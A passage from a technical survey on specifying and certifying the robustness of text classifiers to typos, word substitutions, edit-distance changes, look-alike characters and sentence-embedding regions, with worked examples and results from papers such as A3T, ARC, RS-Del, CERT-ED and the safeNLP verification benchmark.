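"Graet film" is not in the set, because the swap would have to change a word that the other rule inserted. The ban on overlaps prevents one change from being applied to the result of another, which the specification of Jia and colleagues also prevents.

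A rule that returns the empty string deletes text, and a rule that returns a longer string inserts text. Users can also write rules for a single task. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues later wrote a rule that repeats question marks and exclamation marks, because reviewers often repeat them. Word lists built from vectors or a thesaurus don't give users this control.

### Training with search and boxes

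Even low limits on the number of edits produce large sets. For a text of 300 characters, a specification that allows four deleted characters and one character replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard contains more than 20 billion strings. Training would ideally use the string on which the network does worst, but there are too many to try them all.

A3T, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, combines search with interval bounds to approximate the worst error over a text's variants. The search may miss the worst variant, so it can underestimate the error. Interval bounds enclose the variants in a box, which gives each position its own range. They overestimate the error because the box also contains points that match no text. Deleting a letter moves all later letters one place to the left, so A3T can use boxes only for rules that preserve the length of the text.

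The researchers divided the rules by hand, assigning synonyms and keyboard slips to boxes, and deletions, insertions, duplicated words and swaps to the search. For each training text, the program first uses the search rules to find the few variants that cause the largest errors. It then builds a box around each variant to cover synonyms and keyboard slips, and trains the network on the largest resulting error bound.

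A shortcut reduces the computation needed to build the boxes. Suppose the text "ab" lies at (0, 0), one keyboard slip turns it into "zb" at (1, 0), and another turns it into "ag" at (0, 1). To allow two slips, the program doubles each point's distance from "ab", which gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle contains "zg" at (1, 1), although the program never generated that string. The program then encloses the triangle in a box.

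Swaps also preserve length, so boxes could have covered them. A version of the method that used only boxes did as well as A3T on news items, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 58.8%, not far above guessing, on single sentences from film reviews.

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness by running each network on every variant of every test text, which was feasible when the sets of variants were small enough. A text counted as correct only if the network classified all its variants correctly. On AG News, they allowed two swaps and two keyboard slips in the first 35 characters. A network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 87.5% on the unaltered texts and 60.1% on this stricter measure. A3T raised the second figure to 86.8% and left the first almost unchanged. The ordinary network misclassified one altered science item, in which a company "wins granf to st8dy peptides", as world news.

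Short sentences were much harder. On film-review sentences, one swap and one slip reduced a character-level network's accuracy from 77.0% to 23.0%. A3T raised this to 48.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 70.2%. A3T provides no certificates because it relies partly on a search that can miss the worst variant.

### A proof for networks that read in order

A year later, the same researchers supplied the missing proof for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers called its state. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) illustrates their method, ARC, with the phrase "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". Applying each rule at most once gives nine possible phrases, including the original.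 Several begin with the same words, which put the LSTM in the same state, so ARC needs to compute each shared beginning only once.

Let H(j, u) be the set of states that the network can be in after the first j words of the original, where u records how many times each rule has acted so far. A state can enter this set in two ways:

- The network reads word j unchanged, starting from a state in H(j − 1, u).
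- A rule replaces the last s words, and the network reads the replacement, starting from a state in H(j − s, u′), where u′ is u with one use of that rule fewer.

For example, after "to the" with one deletion, the set holds two states, one from reading only "the" and the other from reading only "to". ARC encloses both states in one box and the vectors of "film" and "movies" in another, then computes with boxes instead of single states. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text and depends on the limits, but not on the number of variants.

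An LSTM trained with ARC had a certified accuracy of 72.5% on film-review sentences with up to two words replaced by synonyms and up to two stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") deleted. Running all the variants showed that it was correct and robust on 77.0% of the sentences, so ARC missed few of the robust cases. With ordinary training, the network was robust on 68.9%, but ARC could certify only 4.6%, because the boxes are tight only for networks that have learned to keep them small.

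The researchers also trained an LSTM to withstand two synonym substitutions and two duplicated words, then tested it with five of each. The largest set of variants of a sentence had about 10¹⁰ members, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average. The method relies on the network processing a text in steps, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers, which process all the words together.

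### Edit distance and random deletion

Rules need an author who can foresee the changes. Edit distance needs only a unit and a number. It is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, also known as Levenshtein distance, and the perturbation set of radius r is

N_r(x) = { x′ : dist(x, x′) ≤ r }

Word-level edit distance counts an extra word at the front of a text as one edit, although it shifts every other word. The unit can also be a character, a byte of a file or a machine instruction, and the number of edits depends on which is used. Deleting "not" and the space after it counts as four character edits or one word edit.

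*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies such sets with randomized smoothing. The classifier makes each random copy of the input by deleting each token (whatever the unit is) independently with probability p.

Suppose that an attacker replaces r tokens. Delete the same positions from the original and from the altered version. With probability p^r, the deletion removes all r altered tokens, and the two copies are then identical and cast the same vote. Only the remaining copies, a share of 1 − p^r, can vote differently. If the winning class had a share m of the vote, its share after the attack is at least

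m − (1 − p^r)

and the answer stands if this exceeds 1/2. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.95, five replacements leave at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.590) = 0.54, which is enough. Six could leave as little as 0.48, so the certified radius is 5.

The calculation changes slightly when the attacker only adds or only removes tokens. If the attacker adds r tokens, all of them are deleted with probability p^r, leaving an ordinary random copy of the original. The winning class therefore keeps a share of at least p^r × m, which allows six added tokens in the example. Removing a few tokens has less effect, because the classifier already votes on texts with most of their words missing. If the attacker removes r tokens, a random copy of the original loses all of those tokens with probability p^r and becomes a random copy of the altered text. The new share is therefore at least (m − 1 + p^r)/p^r, which stays above one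 half for up to 21 removed tokens.

Replacements are the worst case, and Huang and colleagues prove that the bound for r replacements holds for any mixture of r edits. The program itself never has to insert or replace anything. The copies that the proof treats as identical are in fact identical, so the proof needs no estimated constant like the one in CluCERT.

### How many edits the certificates cover

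The radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous. With m = 1, the condition becomes p^r > 1/2, so r can be at most 6 if the program deletes 90% of the tokens and at most 138 if it deletes 99.5%. A larger radius requires a classifier that can work from even fewer tokens.

Huang and colleagues tested this on malware detection, with bytes as tokens. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to tasks with more than two classes and applied it to text, with words as tokens and the pretrained language model RoBERTa as the voter. With more than two classes, the winning class must lead the runner-up by more than 2(1 − p^r). The first three rows of the table come from RS-Del and the rest from CERT-ED. The last column follows from the formula.

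| Task (dataset) | Share deleted | Accuracy (without smoothing) | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (Sleipnir2) | 90% of bytes | 97.1% (98.9%) | 6 bytes | 6 |
| Malware (Sleipnir2) | 99.5% of bytes | 96.5% (98.9%) | 137 bytes | 138 |
| Malware (Sleipnir2) | 99.9% of bytes | 83.7% (98.9%) | 688 bytes | 692 |
| News topics (AG News) | 80% of words | 93.3% (94.8%) | 2 words | 3 |
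| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90% of words | 88.3% (93.5%) | 2 words | 6 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 90% of words | 97.8% (98.0%) | 6 words | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 90% of words | 98.3% (99.2%) | 6 words | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 95% of words | 92.1% (94.2%) | 8 words | 13 |

For malware, the median certified radius is at or just below the maximum in every row, so it depends more on the chosen deletion rate than on the files. The classifier recognizes malware from one byte in 200 almost as well as from the whole file. For film reviews, the median is 2 out of a possible 6, because the vote is closer when the program keeps only about 23 words of an average review.

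RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% on malware at a radius of 128 bytes. A set of that radius around a 10-kilobyte file has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ members. To show that this radius is useful, Huang and colleagues ran a widely used collection of hand-written detection rules on sample files and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. An attacker could therefore evade most of these rules with edits that the certificates cover. But the certified radius of 137 bytes is typically about 0.06% of a file, and nothing limits an attacker to so few edits. Four of the six published attacks that the researchers tried went well beyond the certified distance.

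For harmless files, the set also includes edits that should change the label. Changing the address from which a program downloads its updates may take only a few dozen bytes, yet it can make a harmless program malicious. A certificate for the original then guarantees that the classifier labels the altered file harmless. Huang and colleagues regard robustness for harmless files as less important, since attackers have little reason to make them look malicious. They let the user change the voting threshold to favour the malicious class, which raised the median radius for that class to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

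*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion separately, each with its own type of random change. The radius has different units for each operation. For reordering, it is the total number of places by which words move, and for insertion it also includes a distance between word vectors. The best certified accuracy averaged 90.2% across the four operations, three datasets and two networks, compared with an average ordinary accuracy of 91.2% without smoothing.

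This score has no minimum radius, so it can't be compared with the 91% for 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues object in *CERT-ED* that the Text-CRS certificates give no edit-distance guarantee for texts of more than two words, because they cover only some of the texts within any given edit distance. One reason may be how Text-CRS treats insertion. Adding a word at the front moves all the others, so the reordering part of the distance grows with the length of the text even though there is only one edit.

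Random deletion gives statistical guarantees and needs thousands of runs per text. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify character edits with a single run and no randomness. They compute an upper bound, G, on how much one edit can change the winning class's lead over any other class. If the lead is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, so the answer cannot change. G is the product of one bound for each layer, and the researchers rescale the layers during training to keep G from exceeding 1.

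The AG News network had an accuracy of 74.8%. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one character edit and 13.9% for two. Testing every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 variants per item, showed that the network was correct and robust on 62.1% of the items. This test took 29 seconds per item, while the certificate took 0.01 seconds.

However, the constraint on G reduces accuracy. On film-review sentences, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training and 63% to 67% with the constraint. Always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%. The method also applies only to convolutional networks.

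### Food, doses and "not"

All these certificates take the edit-distance set as given. A few cases show how well it matches the right answers:

| Change | Character edits | Word edits | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a good film" → "a food film" | 1 | 1 | the verdict disappears |
| "not worth seeing" → "worth seeing" | 4 | 1 | the verdict is the opposite |
| "take 5 mg" → "take 50 mg" | 1 | 1 | a safe dose may become a dangerous one |
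| "take 5 mg" → "take 5mg" | 1 | 2 | none |
| "the film" → "teh film" | 2 | 1 | none |

No edit-distance radius separates harmful changes from harmless ones. A radius large enough to allow the typo "teh" also allows a change that makes a dose ten times too large. When distance is counted in words, deleting a space is a larger change than deleting "not". Huang and colleagues give a similar example in their first paper, where "He hates cat" is one word away from "He likes cat".

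How much this matters depends on the text and the task. A spam message of 228 words will usually still be spam after someone changes six of them, and a long review that repeats its verdict can keep the same verdict after two edits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their second paper that sentiment may rest on a single adjective, whereas fake news detection tends to draw on the whole text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the AG News items they could certify averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those they couldn't. They suggest that a single character usually matters less in a longer text.

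User-written rules can also change a text's meaning. The keyboard rule in A3T can change "good" to "food", because "f" is next to "g". It also treats number keys as neighbours, so unless the user excludes digits, it can change "study" to "st8dy" or a dose of 5 mg to 6 mg. A rule that swaps letters can turn "marital law" into "martial law", which could move a news item to another topic. Some ready-made lists of stop words contain "not", so a rule that deletes stop words can remove a negation.

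But whoever writes a rule can correct it. The rule could match only whole words of at least four letters without digits, and return only swaps that do not appear in a dictionary. It then can't turn "marital" into "martial", and it leaves "not" and "5" unchanged. However, the set also loses slips such as "form" for "from", which most readers would correct without noticing. Edit distance can't be corrected this way, because its only settings are the unit, the radius and the types of edit.

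*Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes an intermediate specification with three parts: the probability that each position changes, the share of positions that change, and the permitted replacements for each character. A deletion replaces a character with nothing, and an insertion replaces one character with two. Setting the probability to zero for digits would protect the dose.

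Using a share of the characters instead of a fixed number also adapts the set to the length of the text. At 5%, the program changes 15 characters in a 300-character news item but none in "good film", because it rounds down. The probabilities matter when the program draws random variants for training, but a guarantee over the whole set depends only on which positions can change.

### Different codes, same visible text

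Some changes alter the stored text but not what a reader sees. For example, one Cyrillic letter looks like the Latin "a" in most fonts but has a different code in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters. Unicode also includes invisible characters, and it can represent "é" either as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. Since readers see the same text either way, these changes can't alter the right answer in any task that depends only on what they read.

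Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Boucher and colleagues in which a single invisible character markedly reduced a model's performance and three made most models useless.

Edit distance describes look-alike substitutions badly. If someone replaces all 40 letters of a sentence with look-alikes, the text looks the same but the edit distance is 40, far beyond the two to eight word changes that certificates for text cover. A rule that lists each letter's look-alikes and can be applied any number of times describes the set of variants directly.

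For many of these changes, a program can also guarantee the same answer without any proof about the network, by converting every variant to one standard form before the model reads it. Merging the two encodings of "é" carries none of the risk of merging chains of synonyms, because Unicode defines the two as equivalent. Merging look-alike characters needs more care. The digit 1 resembles a lowercase "l" in some fonts, but treating them as the same character would erase the difference between two part numbers that differ only in that character.

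The difference between look-alike characters also matters in some tasks. A filter for fraudulent web addresses should flag an address in which a Cyrillic letter replaces the "a" in a bank's name. A specification that requires the same answer for all look-alikes is over-inclusive for that filter, and converting the address to a standard form would remove the substitution it needs to detect.

Alternative tokenizations are different again, because even the stored characters stay the same. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most strings can be split in more than one way. For a string s, the set is

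{ (t₁, …, t_k) : joining t₁ to t_k gives s }

If the vocabulary contains every possible piece, "film" can be split into tokens in eight ways, from the single token "film" to four separate letters, and a string of n characters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. A tokenizer normally picks one standard split, so people who type text don't produce the others, but a program that sends tokens directly to the model can. If the task depends only on the text, every split has the same right answer. This holds even for the web address filter, since all splits of an address contain the same characters, including any Cyrillic letter.

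Tokenization also complicates certificates for ordinary typing errors. One wrong letter can change how the tokenizer splits a whole word, so a single character edit may become several token edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this among the obstacles to extending their method to transformers. CERT-ED avoids the problem by deleting whole space-separated words before the model's tokenizer splits the remaining text.

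## Regions around sentence vectors

Word lists, rewriting rules and edit limits all describe changes to text. A specification can instead describe a region around the vectors that represent the text inside a model. This allows the use of tools built for images, which can already check a network on every vector in a region. The user then supplies only a vector and a radius, rather than a thesaurus or a list of typing errors. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists four methods from 2019 to 2021 that use balls around word vectors to verify recurrent networks and transformers.

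### Every point in the ball, or only the words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish two properties that such a ball can express. Let x be the vectors of all the words in a text, joined into one long list of numbers. A network f has continuous robustness at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The network has discrete robustness if the same equation holds for every x′ in the ball that consists entirely of real word vectors. These points are a subset of the ball, so continuous robustness implies discrete robustness. The converse is generally false, because the equation may fail at a point in the ball that includes a vector matching no real word.

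For example, suppose the neighbourhood contains only the words "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (1, 0) and "fine" at (0, 1). The network gives a word at (a, b) the score 1.2 − a − b and answers "positive" if the score is above 0. The three words score 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the network classifies them all correctly, and discrete robustness holds for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around "good". Continuous robustness fails for the same ball because it contains the point (0.7, 0.7), which scores −0.2, even though no word has this vector. A verifier can prove continuous robustness only for radii below about 0.85. A ball that small excludes "great" and "fine", so the certificate covers only "good", which a tester could check by running the network once.

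La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that continuous robustness is in general an ill-posed property for language. A region with a more complicated shape could exclude the bad point and still include the safe words, but they note that such shapes require too much computation for practical use. Also, when a verifier disproves the continuous property, its counterexample will usually be a vector that no text produces.

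The discrete property avoids this but offers little new. With the ℓ∞ norm, it allows each word to change to any word within distance ε, so it is a word list with a simple membership rule. It therefore has the faults of such lists, including a fixed number of words.

### From one sentence to a box

Sentence embeddings remove the need for sentences to have a fixed length. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT maps a whole sentence to one vector and is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a", but their vectors can still be close.

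The discrete property is much harder to use with sentence vectors. A program can check every word in a vocabulary to find which ones lie in a ball, but it can't list every possible sentence, and no known procedure turns a vector back into the sentences that produce it. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the fact that every sentence has a vector but not every vector has a sentence. They also use it for any other mismatch between distance and meaning, such as two unrelated sentences with nearby vectors.

 

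According to *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the software behind this work, copying the method for images and drawing a small ball around each sentence vector is "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". This is because a proof over such a ball gives no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

Casadio and colleagues instead let altered sentences determine the region. They worked on two tasks. In the first, a chatbot must recognize when a user asks whether it is human, which some laws require it to answer truthfully. The data are 6,800 questions from a collection called R-U-A-Robot. In the second, it must recognize medical questions, using 2,917 examples. The method has six steps:

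1. Perturb the sentence. Programs add typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), delete, repeat or reorder words, and change the grammar. A language model, Polyjuice or Vicuna, supplies rephrasings.
2. Embed the original and its variants with the sentence encoder.
3. Enclose the vectors in the smallest box that contains them all.
4. Rotate the coordinate axes towards the directions in which the vectors vary most, so that the box fits more tightly.
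5. Train the network on the boxes. Within each box, a search moves step by step towards points with a larger error, with steps scaled to the width of the box in each direction. The network then learns to classify those points correctly.
6. Verify that the network gives the same, correct answer at every point of each box.

The tightest convex region around the points is their convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around them. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

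Verification covers only the last part of the system, a network with 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs (4,226 parameters). The encoder before it, which is not verified, has at least 22 million parameters. The proof is about vectors, so it applies to a sentence only if the encoder maps that sentence to a vector inside the box.

### Three measures and a small example

Casadio and colleagues use three measures to describe a collection of regions:

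- Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves that the answer is correct throughout.
- Generalisability is the share of newly generated variants whose vectors fall inside at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from a different class.

An example in two dimensions shows how they conflict. Suppose the encoder places "Are you a robot?" at (2, 2) and three variants at (1, 1.2), (3, 2.8) and (4, 4). The network classifies a vector (a, b) as a question about identity if a − b is less than 1.5. Four more variants, not used to build the region, lie at (2.3, 2.2), (1.4, 1.5), (3.4, 3.5) and (3, 3.5).

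| Region | New variants inside | Largest a − b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of radius 0.5 around the original | 1 of 4 | 1 | proof |
| Square of radius 2 around the original | 4 of 4 | 4 | counterexample |
| Box around the original and its variants | 4 of 4 | 2.8 | counterexample |
| Rotated box | 3 of 4 | 0.2 | proof |

The small square is easy to verify but misses most of the new variants. The large square contains them all, along with the corner (4, 0), where the network gives the wrong answer. The ordinary box also contains a point where the network is wrong, (4, 1.2), although all the sentences lie close to a diagonal line. The rotated box bounds a + b (from 2.2 to 8) and a − b (from −0.2 to 0.2) instead of a and b, so it follows the diagonal and leaves out the empty corners.

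Now suppose the encoder places "Do you like robots?" at (3, 3.1). This point lies inside the rotated box, so the proof guarantees that the network will mistake the sentence for a question about identity. Rotation makes the box fit the vectors better, but it can't separate sentences that the encoder places close together.

### Balls against boxes

Casadio and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm in their experiments, so the balls were cubes. The boxes in the table enclose word-level variants for the robot questions and Polyjuice rephrasings for the medical ones. The last three columns give the share of regions that each of two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, could verify.

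| Region | Average volume | New variants inside | ERAN, ordinary training | Marabou, ordinary training | Marabou, training on the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.95% | 88.67% | – | – |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% | 12.17% |
| Robot: boxes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.09% | 97.86% | – | – |
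| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% | 57.45% |
| Medical: boxes | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% | 82.24% |

The small cubes have by far the best proof rates with ordinary training, so someone who looked only at verifiability would choose them. But for the medical questions, they contain only ten of 11,209 new variants.

Comparing the boxes with the larger cubes is more informative. For the robot questions, the two have similar volumes, and the boxes do better on both measures. For the medical questions, the boxes have about 200 times the volume of the cubes and are still easier to verify, so their shape clearly helps. However, they contain only 28 more of the new variants, so generalisability hardly improves.

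Training on the boxes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each task. Adding the altered sentences to the training data, without searching the boxes for errors, did not help, and Marabou's proof rate for the medical boxes fell from 61.57% to 38.22%. Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of their training to the meaning captured by the boxes. The results for the robot questions support this only weakly, since training on the larger cubes gave a proof rate of 41.93% for the same boxes, close to the 45.12% in the table. The difference was greater for the medical boxes, at 66.22% against 82.24%.

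The percentage proved also depends on the verifier. On the medical boxes, with the network trained on them, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. A fourth tool, CORA, proved 29.10% with boxes and 55.73% with zonotopes, whose slanted sides can fit the vectors more closely. Some of the apparent lack of robustness in an experiment may therefore be due to the tool's limitations.

The generalisability figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. They count variants in all the regions, including those that no verifier could prove. A single large box around nearly all the robot questions had the highest score, 50.91%, but a verifiability of zero. The new variants also come from the same training sentences, and mostly from the same kinds of alteration, as the variants used to shape the boxes. The figures therefore show how well a box covers more output from the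 same programs, and are weaker evidence of how well it covers questions that people will think of.

A later experiment mixed character changes, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings, and measured the share of variants that fell inside proved boxes. After training and filtering out dissimilar sentences, this share was 21.65% for robot questions and 70.6% for medical questions. Larger encoders did worse, with one of 2.7 billion parameters reaching 13.52% and 25.48% without the filter.

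Casadio and colleagues propose placing such a network in front of a chatbot, so that questions about identity or health go to a system with fixed answers. They suggest using the proved boxes together with the network. But the network already classifies every vector in a proved box correctly, so checking the boxes too would not catch more questions. The training has a clearer practical benefit. It raised the share of altered robot questions that the network recognized from 71.86% to 94.66%, though it also caused more false alarms.

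### A rephrasing that asks something else

The quality of a box depends on the sentences used to build it. One question in the robot data reads "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector lies in the box, a proof guarantees that the network will treat it as if it still included that question. The specification is then too broad, and the verifier can't detect this because it works only with the vectors.

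Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge 290 altered sentences. Among 50 Vicuna rephrasings for the robot task, one judge found that 20% no longer had the stated label, and the other found 24%. For alterations by fixed rules, the figures were about 1% and 5%. These are rough estimates, because the judges often disagreed about which sentences had changed label. If each rephrasing has a one-in-five chance of changing the label, independently of the others, about two thirds of boxes built from five rephrasings would contain at least one sentence with the wrong label.

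The reported embedding error is far lower, at most three boxes in 3,400 (0.09%) for the robot questions and none for the medical ones. The two results are compatible because they count different things. To measure embedding error, Casadio and colleagues altered sentences that the dataset labels negative and checked whether any fell into a box. They did not count rephrasings of positive sentences that had lost their meaning, as in their example, because the method assumes that a rephrased positive sentence keeps its label.

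It finds some encoder errors. For example, "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", fell into a box of questions about identity. Other cases may reflect doubtful labels. The dataset labels the jumble "are robot you you a" as negative, although shuffling the words of a positive question could produce something very similar.

The filter removes variants whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original. It raised the share of proved robot boxes from 15.92% to 21.89%, but the number of boxes with a known embedding error rose from one to three. Since the filter uses the same encoder, it can't be relied on to detect sentences that the encoder has embedded wrongly.

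The harm from an over-inclusive box depends on the class. A chatbot that says it is a machine when nobody asked is a minor nuisance. If the boxes were meant to contain only safe requests, the same error would mean certifying a dangerous request as safe.

### Regions defined by active neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define regions without measuring distances between inputs. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is above 0. For each class, they record which neurons are active for nearly all the training examples and which are inactive for nearly all of them. If A is the first group and D the second, the specification is

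{ every neuron in A is active and every neuron in D is inactive } r ← f(x) { class(r) = c }

The robot question example shows why such a region can be large. Suppose the network computes h = max(0, a − b − 0.5) and recognizes a question about identity when h is below 1, which is the same rule as before. The neuron is inactive for the original question and its three variants, so the pattern requires it to be inactive. The region is therefore the whole half-plane where a − b is at most 0.5, which contains all four new variants. The proof is immediate because h is 0 everywhere in this region.

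Geng and colleagues tested the idea on images. For handwritten digits, they could verify regions that covered 84% of the data, whereas balls around individual images tend to be too small to include unseen images. The same construction would work for a network that takes sentence vectors as input.

A drawback of using this region to specify what the network ought to do is that the region comes from the network's own behaviour. Retraining changes the neurons, so it also changes the specification. If the network has learned to treat two kinds of sentence alike, they may well share a pattern. In the example, "Do you like robots?" at (3, 3.1) also leaves the neuron inactive, so the half-plane wrongly includes it, as the rotated box does.

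### Text in the verification competition

The annual verification competition added the boxes of Casadio and colleagues in 2024 as a benchmark called safeNLP. The benchmark appeared again in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and in the regular track of the 2026 edition. safeNLP contains 1,080 boxes from the two tasks, built from character changes, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings. Each tool has 20 seconds to determine whether the network gives the positive answer throughout a box.

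Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A third tool, PyRAT, solved 1,047. The benchmark is no longer difficult for the best verifiers on networks of this size.

The 662 counterexamples are harder to interpret. Each is a list of 30 numbers inside a box, and the competition doesn't require a sentence that produces it. Some may correspond to questions a user could type, while others may match no text, like the point (0.7, 0.7) between "great" and "fine". The meaning of the 418 proofs is also uncertain, because nobody has checked every rephrasing that shaped those boxes.

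## Linguistic rules and edits that must change the answer

Word lists, edit limits and boxes around sentence vectors all require the answer to stay the same. At best, they can exclude "the movie was not good" from the sentences they cover. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a specification that includes such sentences and gives each its own right answer. A model passes if it handles the altered sentences about as well as ordinary ones, whether or not the alteration changes the right answer.

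### A rule for negation

The proposal of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska rests on linguistic rules. A rule R takes a text s and a task T and produces a set of texts S′, and the oracle must accept every one of them as an instance of the task. The rule may add, remove or replace any number of words. Let p be the model's performance on the task in general, p′ its performance on the texts in S′, and τ a small tolerance. The model is semantically robust to R at s if

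E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over S′. Applying the rule to every text in a test set gives a global version of the property.

The main example is "shallow negation", which reverses the sentiment of a sentence once. From "the movie was good" it produces "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". It cannot produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", because that sentence negates twice. The original is positive and all three new sentences are negative, so a model that still answers "positive" gets all three wrong.

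Suppose the model classifies 90% of ordinary reviews correctly and τ is 0.05. To pass, it must classify at least 85% of the negated sentences correctly. With three sentences, one mistake lowers its accuracy to 67% and it fails. If the rule produced 20 sentences, the model could get three wrong and still pass.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also define a two-sided condition, bounded invariance, which requires the average to lie within τ of p. Their one-sided condition is logically weaker, since any model that meets bounded invariance also meets it, although they call it the stronger of the two. It is still the more sensible choice, because a model should not fail for doing better on negated sentences than on ordinary ones.

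A rule can also generate word replacements, so the framework includes word lists as a special case. The framework can't express robustness over a ball of vectors, because rules produce only texts.

### Results for small networks and BERT

The experiments used SST-2, the film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained four types of small network, 20 of each, with about 40,000 parameters per network. All four types averaged about 90% accuracy on the ordinary test sentences.

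They then generated test sentences from templates with a known label. One negation template reads "It is false that this [thriller] movie is [very] [good]", and a program fills the brackets from short lists. Two other groups of templates covered sarcasm and mixed sentiment, such as a bad plot in a good movie. The table gives the accuracy on these sentences, where random guessing would score 50%.

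| Model | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 40% | 47% | 51% |
| Fully connected, trained on balls | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 38% | 48% | 48% |
| Convolutional, trained on balls | 47% | 45% | 17% |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 48% | 51% | 56% |
| LSTM, with added examples | 64% | 64% | 48% |
| Self-attention, ordinary training | 48% | 55% | 52% |
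| Self-attention, with added examples | 60% | 56% | 62% |
| BERT | 79% | 70% | 85% |

None of the small networks with ordinary training did much better than guessing. Adding hand-collected examples of a phenomenon to the training data helped the LSTMs with negation and mixed sentiment, and the self-attention networks with negation and sarcasm. BERT did far better even without such examples, although its accuracy on ordinary sentences was also 90%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its extensive pretraining matters more than its depth.

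The rows marked "trained on balls" are for networks trained with interval bound propagation to be robust within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 around each word vector. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that robustness in this classical sense does not carry over to linguistic phenomena and sometimes worsens performance on them. The fully connected networks got much worse at mixed sentiment. The convolutional networks improved significantly on negation, but only to about chance level.

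This result is weak evidence about networks trained on lists of synonyms. The vectors in the experiment span a distance of about 3.17, so a ball of radius 0.01 around a word probably contained no other word. Still, we have no reason to expect synonym training to teach negation, since "not" is never a synonym of any word in the sentence.

### Averages, oracles and templates

Semantic robustness concerns an average, so unlike a certificate, it does not cover every member of a set. The three mistakes that the definition tolerates could include "the movie was not good". Requiring the model to be right on every sentence would be easy to check for templates, because ten genres, ten adverbs and ten adjectives give 1,000 sentences, and a tester can run the model on all of them.

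In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly, which average accuracy can conceal. They tested 13 language models, the most recent of which were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on reworded factual questions and mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly and averaged 51.0% over all wordings, so it would pass a test of average accuracy with a tolerance of 0.02. Yet for 30.8% of the questions, its answers were graded differently depending on the wording. Across all models and datasets, this happened in up to 47% of the question sets. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% on school mathematics problems, compared with 94.0% on the original wording.

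One advantage of an average is that it tolerates faulty variants. Faghih and colleagues used one language model to check that each rewording asked for the same information, and a second to check that the two questions entailed each other. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases. If 5% of rewordings were faulty, independently of one another, about 23% of sets with five rewordings would contain at least one. A model that answered every question correctly as worded could then fail the strict test on those sets, while its average would fall by at most a few points. Faghih and colleagues' results held up under stricter checks by several judges.

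*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompt wording, uses a looser check than exact equivalence. It accepts a change that preserves the expected answer and the information needed to find it.

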